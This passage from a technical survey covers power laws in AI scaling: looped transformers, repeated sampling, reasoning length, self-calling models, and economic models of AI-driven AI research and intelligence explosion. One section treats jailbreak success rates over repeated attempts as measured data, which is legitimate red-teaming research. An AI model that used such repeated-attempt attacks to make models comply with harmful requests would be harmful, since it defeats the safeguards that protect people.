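The table shows how many times as much compute a standard transformer needs to reach the same loss. A constant multiple means a better coefficient, and a rising one means a better exponent. Most entries for shared weights are calculated from the reported gap between separate and shared weights.

| Model with the boundary operator | Advantage at 10¹⁸ FLOPs | Advantage at 10²⁰ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
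| One pass | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Growing to four passes, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Growing to four passes, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

The advantage rises in every row, including the first, which has no loop. Two passes with shared weights did about as well as one pass with the operator, so looping by itself added almost nothing. Giving each pass its own weights improved the result by a nearly constant factor. Weight sharing therefore affected the coefficient, which agrees with Schwethelm and colleagues. The higher exponent came from the operator and from growth.

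Chen and colleagues suggest that both changes help a model use its depth. In a standard transformer, the vectors passed between layers grow with depth, so later layers make proportionally smaller changes. The operator counteracts this. Growth avoids using compute for depth early in training, when the model may not yet need it. In support of this idea, the operator improved only the coefficient when the researchers increased width and kept depth fixed. Experiments that vary only width could therefore miss the effect.

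The exponent rises only slightly, from 0.1113 for the standard transformer to 0.1168 for the growing model with separate weights. With these exponents, the advantage increases by about 12 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. Chen and colleagues calculated the measured advantage from the losses themselves, so it doesn't depend on the fitted loss floor. But it does require careful tuning. When they gave the one-pass model the settings tuned for a standard transformer, the improvement in its exponent disappeared.

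They also trained a growing model with 7.4 billion parameters at eight times the largest budget used in the ladders. Its loss was 0.03 nats below the prediction. Their estimate that a standard transformer would need 1.8 times as much compute and their projection of a 2.7-fold advantage at 10²⁵ FLOPs both rely on extrapolating the standard model's curve. These results are evidence against Liu and Gore's universality hypothesis, under which architecture changes only the coefficients, but a difference of 5 percent over a 100-fold range of compute is not strong evidence.

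### Conditions in which sharing weights helps

Looping can still be worthwhile if a model has other parameters to replace those lost to weight sharing. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, so designers can add parameters without adding much compute per token. *SMELT* (2026) used this design to match looped and ordinary models on parameters, compute per token and the memory needed for earlier tokens. Running the middle half of the layers twice saved 6.8 to 18.0 percent of the training compute in models with up to 54 billion parameters.

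These savings are consistent with the value of φ because Schwethelm and colleagues measured the combined effect of repeating layers and having fewer parameters, while *SMELT* removed the effect of having fewer parameters. *SMELT* also reports that the looped model's loss fell faster with compute, which suggests a better exponent. Chen and colleagues note that this work used proprietary data and architecture.

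Weight sharing also helps when training data are scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models on the same 100 million tokens 10 times. Larger models began to overfit, but extra passes added depth without adding parameters that could memorize the text. The best number of passes rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest. Models with extra passes matched the best loss of a one-pass model with less than half the compute, even after the researchers had tuned the one-pass model to limit overfitting. Models with separate weights for each pass did not beat the one-pass model, so the benefit came from sharing. On fresh text, the best number of passes stayed between one and two at every budget.

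### Small recursive models

Two 2025 models closely related to looped transformers, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), prompted stronger claims for recursion. According to Chen and colleagues, they did about as well on reasoning tasks as the best models then available, despite being much smaller and taking much less compute to train.

Such results show that some puzzles don't require a large model. They are much weaker evidence about scaling, because comparing one small system with one large one doesn't give an exponent. A small network trained for one kind of puzzle also differs from a general language model in its data and objective, as well as in its use of recursion. Measuring recursion's contribution would require training the same network on the same puzzles with fewer passes and checking how much of its advantage remained.

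The same difficulty arises with HRM-Text, a 2026 language model that uses the approach. It has 1 billion parameters, cost about $1,500 to train on 40 billion tokens, and was competitive on reasoning tests with open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. But its developers trained it on pairs of instructions and answers instead of ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that this makes it hard to tell how much looping contributed.

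### A power law in sequence length

The models discussed so far repeat their layers a fixed number of times, however long the input is. Keiblinger (2025), in *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models*, argues that some tasks need a number of sequential steps that grows with the input. One example is executing a computer program in which each instruction determines whether the next one runs. A model with a fixed number of layers can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence. Looping a block eight times raises that number but keeps it fixed, so the model will still fail on a long enough program.

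Keiblinger calls a model recurrence-complete if it can compute any rule in which each state depends on earlier states. Such a model cannot process all positions in parallel. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal state, can have this property. In tests with artificial programs and mazes, a one-layer LSTM handled much longer chains of steps than transformers did.

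Keiblinger then built a model that uses a transformer to read each image of a computer terminal and LSTMs to combine the images over time. It learned to predict the next keystroke in editing sessions reconstructed from the histories of software projects. With the number of parameters fixed, the loss after s training steps roughly followed

loss ≈ A(s) L^(-a(s))

where L is the length of the training sequences. The exponent a(s) rose early in training and later leveled off, so it is partly a measure of how long the model has trained. The theory about sequential steps concerns what a model can represent and does not by itself imply a power law.

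At the same number of training steps, a model given sequences twice as long has been trained on twice as many images, so the extra data could explain its better predictions. One of Keiblinger's replies to this objection is that predictions improved at early positions in the sequence as well as late ones. Both models have the same amount of context at an early position, so the improvement there can't come from having more context. But this doesn't rule out the extra data, which would also improve predictions at every position.

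His comparison by training time is more convincing. Time per step grows in proportion to sequence length, so models trained for the same time have seen roughly the same number of images. The models trained on longer sequences started out behind but eventually reached a lower loss. The total amount of data therefore can't explain their whole advantage.

However, each update in the longer run still averages over more actions, which makes it less noisy. Larger batches of short sequences can also slow progress at first and lower the loss later. A more direct test, which Keiblinger takes up in an appendix, is to use fewer sequences per update as they get longer, so that the number of actions stays fixed. Only an advantage that remains under this control would suggest that the longer chain of recursive steps is the cause.

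## Repeated attempts and longer reasoning

A language model can also use compute after training, while it answers a question, either for a longer chain of reasoning or for several independent attempts at the question. Only the chain is recursive, so the attempts can serve as a control. If they also produce a power law, a power law in the compute used for answering is not evidence of recursion.

### A power law from independent attempts

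In 2024, Brown and colleagues had language models attempt mathematics and coding problems up to 10,000 times each. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. If S is the share of problems that a model solves within k attempts, their results followed

−log S ≈ a k^(-b)

where the constants a and b depended on the model and the benchmark. The quantity −log S is 0.69 when S is 50 percent, 0.11 when S is 90 percent and 0.01 when S is 99 percent. Once a model has solved most of the problems, it is nearly equal to the share still unsolved. Hughes and colleagues found the same relation that year for jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps trying to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

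Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues pointed out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that this result is surprising. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. At p = 0.1, this is 35 percent after 10 attempts and 0.003 percent after 100. On any one problem, the probability that every attempt fails therefore falls exponentially with k, much faster than a power law.

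The average over a benchmark behaves differently because p varies from problem to problem. Suppose that the density of p, which describes how common each value is, behaves as C p^(b-1) near zero. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(-kp), so the average failure rate for large k is about

∫ from 0 to ∞ of C p^(b-1) e^(-kp) dp = C Γ(b) k^(-b)

Substituting u = kp takes the factor k^(-b) out of the integral and leaves Γ(b), the gamma function, which doesn't depend on k. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if −log S follows a power law with exponent b at large k, the density of p must behave as p^(b-1) near zero.

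As with the unseen items in Hutter's model, the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is roughly the share with p below 1/k, which is proportional to k^(-b).

For example, let p follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and 1. Its density is 0.5p^(-1/2), so b is 1/2. The share of problems with p below any value is the square root of that value, so 10 percent of the problems have p below 0.01 and 1 percent have p below 0.0001. The average p is 1/3, and the last column of the table shows what would happen if every problem had that value.

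| Attempts per problem | Average failure rate, p varies | Failure rate, every p = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 10 | 0.270 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 1,000 | 0.028 | about 10⁻¹⁷⁶ |

When p varies across problems, each tenfold increase in attempts beyond the first 10 divides the failure rate by about 3.1, close to the square root of 10. The hardest problems cause this slow decline. A tenth of the problems have p below 0.01, and without them the failure rate after 1,000 attempts would be under 0.00005 instead of 0.028.

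### Tests and forecasts

Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation against the original data, using seven Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems and seven other models on 159 harmful requests. On each problem or request, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, but this was a weak test because it follows from the attempts being independent. The distribution of p across problems was more informative. It had the required tail near zero, and the exponents calculated from it agreed with those fitted directly to the curves, more closely for mathematics than for jailbreaking. But both sets of exponents came from the same attempts, so they should agree if the fitted distribution describes the data well.

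The best evidence for the theory is a case where it predicts no power law and none appeared. For the small model Llama 3 8B, −log S fell faster than any power law. Every harmful request succeeded against it within the sampling limit, so there was no tail of requests with near-zero success rates to slow the fall in the average.

The theory also gives a way to forecast the exponent. This is difficult because the exponent depends on the problems a model almost never solves. If a problem has p = 0.0001, the model has about a 90 percent chance of failing all of 1,000 attempts. The usual method fits a straight line to log(−log S) against log k. Schaeffer and colleagues instead fit a distribution to the success counts, choosing it so that the predicted share of problems with p too small to measure matches the observed share.

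On artificial data with a known exponent, this reduced the relative error about tenfold, or equivalently needed 100 to 10,000 times less compute for the same accuracy. It also worked well when Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a different family of distributions from the one that generated the data. But both families, Beta and Kumaraswamy, behave as a power of p near zero, which is the property that matters most. Real benchmarks may not follow a power of p so closely near zero, and they did not measure the forecasting gain on real benchmarks.

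The explanation leaves open why p should have a power-law tail. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately include a spread of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to results that form a power law. Either way, b depends on both the model and the set of problems, so adding very hard problems to the benchmark could change b without any change to the model. In Schaeffer and colleagues' artificial tests, b was 0.15, which means that halving the unsolved share takes about 100 times as many attempts.

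This derivation uses no recursion. Testing a claim that recursion has its own exponent, such as Eastwood's 2.24, therefore requires independent attempts as a control.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that training curves might have a similar origin. The loss would be a sum of terms that shrink at different rates, and a single power-law term would dominate once compute is large enough. This could explain why the curve becomes cleaner at large scale, but not where the power law comes from, because one of the terms is already a power law.

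### Solving a problem and choosing the answer

Counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right assumes that someone can recognize the right one. A proof checker or a set of software tests can identify it, but many questions have no such check. In *Scaling over Scaling*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported both the share of questions with at least one correct attempt and the accuracy of a majority vote over the attempts. They used two small reasoning models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model.

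On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model with 1.5 billion parameters included the correct answer among its 32 attempts for 96.5 percent of the questions. The majority vote was right for only 39.4 percent. GPQA questions have four answer choices, so random guessing would find the correct one for 68 percent of questions after 4 guesses and 90 percent after 8. The model's figures were 71.7 and 85.4 percent, so the rise with more attempts could come mostly from guessing.

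Guessing matters much less on AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. The same model produced the correct answer at least once on 80.0 percent of the 2024 problems and chose it by majority vote on 53.3 percent.

Using another model to score the attempts doesn't necessarily close the gap. Hariri, Chen and colleagues note in their August 2026 review, *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, that accuracy can fall as the number of candidates grows. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the scoring model overrates, and that answer is selected if it gets the highest score. So the power law for solving a problem at least once may not hold for the answers that users receive.

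### When one long chain is worth many short ones

On some problems, independent attempts can't replace a long chain of reasoning. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) built a task to show this in *Let Me Think!*. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links that connect numbered points into two separate networks. It has to say which of two target points is in the same network as a given starting point, so a random guess is right half the time.

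In the simplest version, each network is a single path of length L, with the starting point and the targets at the ends. Mirtaheri and colleagues represent a chain of thought as a series of queries, each of which reveals the neighbors of one point. Following the path takes L − 1 queries and always gives the right answer. With (L − 2)/2 queries or fewer, no method does better than a coin flip. For a path of length 20, 19 queries are enough, but a majority vote over a million chains of 9 queries is still a coin flip, because none of the chains contains any information about the answer.

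In a harder version, the route passes through a series of intersections, where the model can take a short path, a long path or a dead end. A searcher that chooses at random among unexplored paths takes the shortest route with probability 1/(3 × 4^(d-1)), where d sets the number of stages. At d = 5, this is 1 in 768, so it takes about 530 independent tries for an even chance of succeeding at least once. Each additional stage multiplies that number by four. The length of a single chain that explores and backtracks grows only in proportion to d, so one long chain can match exponentially many short ones.

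The proof of the exponential gap applies to the query model, and Mirtaheri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has proved the same restriction for transformers. Their theorem about transformers is weaker and depends on an unproven assumption from complexity theory. It says that a transformer can solve every instance of the task with a chain whose length grows as some fixed power of the network's size. If each chain has a fixed length, however, a majority vote does no better than chance on large networks, even if the number of chains grows as a fixed power of the network's size.

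Their experiments agree with the query model. They trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of reasoning, using the same number of training tokens for each. At d = 5, models trained on complete searches, including wrong turns, always found a valid route. Models trained only on the resulting path succeeded 11.2 percent of the time, and those trained on the shortest path never did. In a version with d = 3, combining many samples from the models trained on short chains improved accuracy at about the rate expected from independent random searches.

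Three existing reasoning models with 32 billion parameters showed a similar pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to get above chance, in part because they first described their general approach. Additional independent attempts helped only beyond that length. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that lengthening the chain eventually helps less, and they suggest that the best mix of the two methods depends on the problem.

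Recursion clearly matters on this task, since matching one sufficiently long chain would take an impractical number of short attempts. But "exponentially" describes how the number of short chains needed grows with the size of the problem, not how error falls with compute. In the simplest version, accuracy stays at 50 percent until the chain reaches a minimum length, which is a threshold rather than a power law. A power law could still appear in an average over problems with many different thresholds, as it did in the quantization model.

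### Comparisons at equal cost

Mirtaheri and colleagues chose a task that requires sequential steps. The evidence is less certain for ordinary benchmarks, where two studies reached opposite conclusions.

*The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared independent reasoning chains with chains that build on previous attempts, using five open models and three reasoning benchmarks. With equal token budgets, the sequential method was more accurate in 95.6 percent of the configurations, by as much as 46.7 percent. The 95.6 percent figure does not measure how performance grows with compute.

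The published accuracies are also too coarse to show the shape of a curve. *The Sequential Edge* gives majority-vote results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, with 6 and 9 sequential chains. Accuracy rose from 46.7 to 56.7 percent on AIME 2025, but only from 60.1 to 61.1 percent on a harder part of GPQA. Any two-parameter formula can fit two points. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gain on AIME 2024 from a new way of weighting the votes is one more correct answer.

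Wang and colleagues instead found that independent attempts did better than sequential rethinking, in which the model was given its previous answer and reasoned again, for up to 32 rounds. A majority vote over independent attempts was more accurate in 21 of their 24 comparisons, tied in two, and less accurate in one. On AIME 2024, the smaller model scored 53.3 percent with 32 independent attempts and 30.0 percent with 32 rounds of rethinking, the same as it scored with a single attempt.

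*The Sequential Edge* compared the methods using equal numbers of tokens, while Wang and colleagues used equal numbers of answers. If a model writes less when it reconsiders an answer than when it starts from scratch, matching the number of answers gives the independent attempts more tokens. Matching tokens can instead favor sequential reasoning, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones in its context, so a token late in a long chain takes more compute than a token in a short one.

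The models also differed. Wang and colleagues attribute their result to errors that carry over from one round to the next, and models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters may be worse than larger ones at noticing their own mistakes. The smaller model often found the correct answer and then abandoned it. It reached the correct answer to 70 percent of the AIME 2024 problems in at least one of its 32 rounds but ended with the correct answer to only 30 percent.

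Hariri and colleagues distinguish between extending one chain of reasoning, sampling complete answers and choosing among them, and searching among unfinished chains. They argue that researchers should not treat these methods as interchangeable ways to use a single "budget". A fair comparison has to include the computation used to generate and score text, and account for any computation avoided by stopping early. It also has to specify the prompt, sampling settings, selection rule and stopping rule, any of which can change the measured accuracy. To support such comparisons, they released about 1.4 million sampled attempts.

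The review also distinguishes exact replay, which reproduces the same outputs, from reproducing the same distribution of results. This matters because a curve based on independent attempts has its usual statistical meaning only if the attempts are random draws from one fixed procedure. Attempts from a guided search are usually related to one another, so (1 − p)^k no longer gives the chance that all k attempts fail.

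### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

More reasoning can also lower accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) designed tasks to elicit this effect. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, followed by up to five irrelevant statements about probability, and must say how many fruits there are. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right without extended reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 percent as its reasoning grew longer. With snippets of computer code as the distractions, it fell to about 80 percent.

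Gema and colleagues varied the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o3. It was more stable on the first task and improved with longer reasoning on the second. In another task, predicting grades, longer reasoning led models to rely on plausible but misleading information. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this.

The researchers tested the effect of reasoning length in two ways. They asked models for different amounts of reasoning, and they also sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. The largest drop in accuracy, from 70 to 30 percent for DeepSeek-R1 with five distractions, appeared in the ranking but not when they varied the requested amount. DeepSeek-R1 may therefore have written more because it was already confused. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined with both methods, which is better evidence that additional reasoning caused errors.

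Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in a survey of 19 open models. In 97 percent of the cases they evaluated, a model used more compute on the questions it got wrong than on those it got right. Difficulty can explain this, since hard questions take longer and produce more errors. Accuracy may therefore fall as the reasoning length chosen by the model increases, even if every extra step helps.

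Gema and colleagues selected tasks on which longer reasoning fails, so their results do not show how common such failures are. On standard arithmetic tests, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Training can also change how reasoning length affects accuracy. In *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025), longer reasoning caused an untrained audio model's accuracy to collapse and gave no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded the quality of the reasoning, accuracy rose to a peak of 77.1 percent at only 35 to 40 tokens.

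### The curves that researchers fitted

These studies describe the effect of additional compute with several kinds of curve, measured against different quantities.

| Study | Quantity that grows | Shape of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Independent attempts, up to 10,000 | Power law in −log S, unless very hard problems are absent |
| Wang and colleagues | Attempts or rounds, up to 32 | Exponential approach to a plateau |
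| Prucs and colleagues | Compute per question, across models | Straight line in the logarithm of compute, then a plateau |
| Mirtaheri and colleagues | Length of one chain | Threshold |
| Gema and colleagues | Length of reasoning | Rising, flat or falling |

Wang and colleagues derived one formula for both independent attempts and sequential rethinking:

F(N) = F_max(1 − (1 − p)^N)

where N is the number of attempts or rounds and F_max is the highest performance the model can reach. The gain from one more attempt is F_max p(1 − p)^N, which shrinks exponentially. With F_max = 0.8 and p = 0.3, it falls below 1 percentage point after 9 attempts. Prairie and colleagues found the same kind of curve for extra passes through a looped model, although they measured loss instead of accuracy.

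When applied to rethinking, the formula assumes that a model never abandons a correct answer, which conflicts with the AIME results. The formula is correct for independent attempts at a single problem, but not for a benchmark where p varies between problems, as Schaeffer and colleagues showed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that p may vary and estimate it separately for each problem when they test the formula.

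They tested the exponential formula by predicting where each problem's gains would level off. For independent attempts, the correlation between predicted and observed values was 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.80 for the larger one. But they estimated p, the chance of success per attempt, from the same 32 attempts that showed where the gains leveled off, so this was not a forecast. For rethinking, their appendix estimates p as k/32 when a model first solves a problem in round k. This gives problems that take more rounds to solve a higher chance of success per round, whereas the standard estimate for this kind of process is 1/k. They did not test the exponential formula against a power law or a logarithm.

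Prucs and colleagues report that accuracy first rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and then levels off. On the easier benchmarks, it levels off below 10¹⁶ FLOPs per question. They conclude that more reasoning can't overcome a model's basic limitations. But each point on their plots is a different model or reasoning setting, so the curve mixes the effect of longer reasoning with differences in size, architecture and training. Accuracy on an easy test must also level off as it approaches 100 percent. Measuring the effect of reasoning alone would require varying its length in a single model.

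Even with clean data, a power law and a logarithm are hard to tell apart when the exponent is small. If the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(-0.1), it is 100 percent after 1 attempt, 79 percent after 10 and 63 percent after 100. A straight line in the logarithm of k through the first and last values gives 82 percent after 10. The difference of 2 or 3 percentage points is less than one question on AIME. The curves diverge only at much larger numbers of attempts. The straight line reaches zero failures at about 260,000 attempts, where the power law still leaves 29 percent of problems unsolved.

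### Models that call themselves

A chain of thought builds on its own output, but it remains a single sequence that eventually fills the model's context window. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) studied models that can instead pause and pass a subtask to a new copy of themselves with an empty context. The copy can delegate parts of its subtask in the same way. It returns only its answer, and the original model continues without having to store the intermediate work.

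This greatly reduces how much text the model has to process at once. Let S be the length of the context, which must be long enough to hold the problem. An ordinary chain of thought that fits in this context can carry out only about S steps. Yang and colleagues proved that a self-calling model can solve any problem that a conventional computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in S, if calls can nest deeply enough.

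This result requires deep nesting. If the number of levels is fixed, self-calling models can do no more than models that periodically summarize their reasoning and discard the original text. Yang and colleagues also proved that summarization is the best possible strategy for any system that keeps its work in a single context, so the additional power comes from the nested calls.

The theorem concerns what a model can compute within a limited context. It doesn't give a scaling exponent for how fast errors fall as compute grows, or show whether training would produce a model that uses its calls well. It also doesn't guarantee any saving in compute. A calculation with exponentially many steps still needs exponentially many tokens, and the calls may have to nest exponentially deep. Solving the same subtask repeatedly can increase the compute needed further unless the system stores earlier results.

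Yang and colleagues tested the approach on logic puzzles in which the solver must decide whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters to fix one value at a time and call itself on the simpler puzzle that remained. It answered 98 percent of the easy puzzles, 95 percent of the medium ones and 64 percent of the hard ones correctly, even though its training included no hard puzzles. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, scored 88, 65 and 51 percent, and guessing would score 50. Because the smaller model had trained on worked solutions to such puzzles and the larger one had only a standard prompt, the comparison does not isolate the effect of recursion.

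A second experiment was better controlled. Yang and colleagues trained the same small transformer to decide whether a player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board, and did so in three ways. All three versions learned from the same searches, but one wrote them as a single chain, another erased and summarized earlier work, and the third called itself on each new position. On test positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the self-calling model reproduced the whole search correctly 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 5.6 percent for the summarizing model and 1.0 percent for the single chain.

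On positions like those in training, all three models named the right outcome at least 96 percent of the time. When the researchers also required the search to be a valid proof of that outcome, the self-calling model succeeded on 96.9 percent of positions, the summarizing model on 90.6 percent and the single chain on 81.6 percent. On a small board with only two possible answers, a model can often name the winner without carrying out the recursive search correctly.

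## Whether AI-assisted AI research produces a power law

A model that calls itself works on one problem with fixed weights. Recursive self-improvement is a much larger loop, in which AI systems help build their successors. In a research note, METR (2026), an organization that measures what AI systems can do, points out that some people apply the term to any such feedback and others only to feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth. Growth could also follow a power law, which requires relatively weak feedback.

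### The growth equation

Let U be the capability of AI systems and R the time, or the number of rounds, that research has continued. A simple model of feedback is

dU/dR = k U^β

where k is a constant and β is the strength of the feedback. If β = 0, better AI does nothing to speed up research. If β = 1, doubling capability doubles the rate of progress.

For any β other than 1, dividing by U^β and integrating gives

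U^(1-β) = U₀^(1-β) + (1 − β)kR

where U₀ is the starting capability. When β is below 1, the starting term matters less as R grows, and the solution approaches

U ≈ ((1 − β)kR)^(1/(1-β))

This is a power law with exponent 1/(1−β), the expression Eastwood also uses. At β = 1, the solution is the exponential U₀e^(kR). When β > 1, U becomes infinite at a finite value of R.

For example, let β = 0.5, k = 1 and U₀ = 1. Then U = (1 + R/2)², so capability is 4 at R = 2, 36 at R = 10 and 2,601 at R = 100. On a log-log plot, the slope gradually approaches the exponent of 2, rising from 1 at R = 2 to 1.67 at R = 10 and 1.96 at R = 100.

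Doubling times are easier to compare with data. Each doubling of U takes 2^(1-β) times as long as the one before.

| β | Long-run growth | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Proportional to R | 2 |
| 0.5 | Proportional to R² | 1.41 |
| 0.8 | Proportional to R⁵ | 1.15 |
| 1 | Exponential | 1 |
| 1.5 | Infinite at a finite R | 0.71 |
| 2 | Infinite at a finite R | 0.50 |

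Under a power law, capability keeps rising but takes longer and longer to double. Every exponent above 1 corresponds to some β between 0 and 1, so matching an observed exponent is weak evidence for recursion unless someone has measured β separately.

### How long each round takes

The equation treats progress as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, shows that this changes the conditions for infinite growth. With β = 2 and k = 1, the continuous equation starting from U = 1 diverges at R = 1. If each round instead adds U² to U, capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. Capability grows extremely fast but is finite after any number of rounds, so if every round takes six months, it is also finite on every future date.

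Divergence therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that capability diverges only if the lengths of the rounds, which he calls generation times, add up to a finite total and capability grows without limit as the rounds continue. Suppose the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. All the rounds then finish within two years, so capability diverges even if each round adds only one unit. If the nth round instead takes 1/n years, a thousand rounds take 7.5 years and a million take 14.4. The total has no upper limit, so capability never diverges, however much each round adds.

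Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months, and developing a new chip-making technology can take decades. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements if the rest of the system stays the same. If each generation multiplied capability by the same factor, growth would accelerate while generations got shorter, then become a faster exponential once they reached their minimum length. It would eventually level off, without following a power law at any stage.

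He also warns against inferring divergence from a short record. Monthly growth of 10, 20 and then 30 percent is faster than exponential, but continuing the pattern would not make capability infinite at any finite date.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists estimate the strength of feedback by comparing research effort with its results. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses the equation

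(1/A) dA/dt = θ A^(-h) E^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software, E is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress at a given moment, and h describes how much harder new improvements become as software gets better. Their ratio, r = λ/h, is the return to research.

If AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, more efficient software lets more of them run, so E is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

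dA/dt ∝ A^(1+λ-h)

This is the growth equation with β = 1 + λ − h, so β is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. Researchers often call the alternatives an explosion and a "fizzle", and in this model a fizzle is a power law.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives an example in which progress consists of research papers. If each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, but there are twice as many AI researchers to write them, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Efficiency then grows roughly as time to the power 1.7. If each doubling takes only 50 percent more papers than the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and efficiency diverges after 8 months.

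The published estimates are on both sides of the threshold.

| Field | Estimated r | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.83, standard error 0.15 | Frequent records of tests and improvements |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Average improvement and number of authors |
| Computer vision | 1.4, range 0.8 to 2.4 | Average improvement and number of authors |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Average improvement and number of authors |
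| Logic-puzzle solvers | 3.5 | Average improvement and number of authors |

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the Stockfish estimate because the other four each rely on a single average rate of improvement. None of the five estimates is statistically distinguishable from 1. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole US economy is only about 0.25.

Even the Stockfish estimate only weakly constrains the exponent of a power law. If λ = 1, the exponent is r/(1−r), which is 4.9 at r = 0.83. It would be 2.1 if r were one standard error lower and 49 if r were one standard error higher.

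Past progress may also be a poor guide to what happens when computing power stops growing. Eth and Davidson estimate that r is between about 1 and 4 after allowing for improvements that the efficiency data don't capture. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers made the past gains while their computers were improving.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, explicitly account for computing power. Using growth rates for OpenAI's staff and computing budget, and assuming that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute, they estimate r at about 0.96. If the number of AI researchers grows but the compute for experiments does not, only the remaining third of the research input increases. This divides r by three, to about 0.3, and puts all their estimates for AI below 1. They acknowledge that the data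 are poor. For example, they do not count academic research, which probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies, so the true r may be higher. They propose experiments such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring their progress.

Eth and Davidson respond to the worry about compute by pointing out that better algorithms let experiments use less of it. They also argue that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, a 30-fold gain could cut training time to a third and leave a tenfold gain for a more capable model. This might keep feedback going for some time, but a minimum generation time would still rule out divergence.

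### What time horizons show

These estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. METR's time horizon is one measure of how capability has grown so far. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the time horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and 2025. METR's January 2026 table gave a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for models released since 2024. If time horizons followed the power law with β = 0.5, each doubling would have taken 41 percent longer than the last. The doubling times shortened instead, so a power law from the growth equation does not fit the data. Whether feedback caused the acceleration is harder to determine.

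METR revised its tasks between the two studies, but this explains little of the change. With the revised tasks, the doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days. The choice of period matters more. The doubling times of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024 are not independent signs of acceleration, because the second period is part of the first. One lasting increase in the growth rate around 2024 could produce both figures. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress. A single increase would leave growth exponential, whereas feedback with β above 1 would keep shortening the doubling time.

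In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent, or about a third of a doubling. If this affected only the newest models in a 23-month window, it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93, which is too small a change to remove the apparent acceleration.

The tasks are now a greater problem, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable and its May 2026 estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. The current tasks therefore cannot show whether doubling times have continued to shorten.

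Ord also points out that a time horizon resembles the average time between failures, which can become infinite without infinite intelligence. If a model has a constant 1 percent chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of a task, its time horizon is 69 minutes. Lowering that chance in equal steps to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 percent raises the horizon to 86, 115, 173 and 346 minutes. One more step, to zero, makes the horizon infinite, although the model has only become perfectly reliable at one kind of task. Steady improvement in reliability can therefore look like explosive growth even when there is no feedback.

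### A steadier measure of capability

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in spring 2024. From September 2024 to September 2026, it rose by about 14 points a year. These results fit a single increase in the rate of progress better than continuing acceleration.

A steady rise in the index is compatible with exponential growth in time horizons because the two measures use different scales. Ord makes the same point about chess, where programs' Elo ratings rise roughly linearly while their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. If a score S rises linearly, it has β = 0, while e^S has β = 1 and S² has β = 0.5. Anyone who claims that AI progress follows a power law therefore has to specify a scale and justify the choice.

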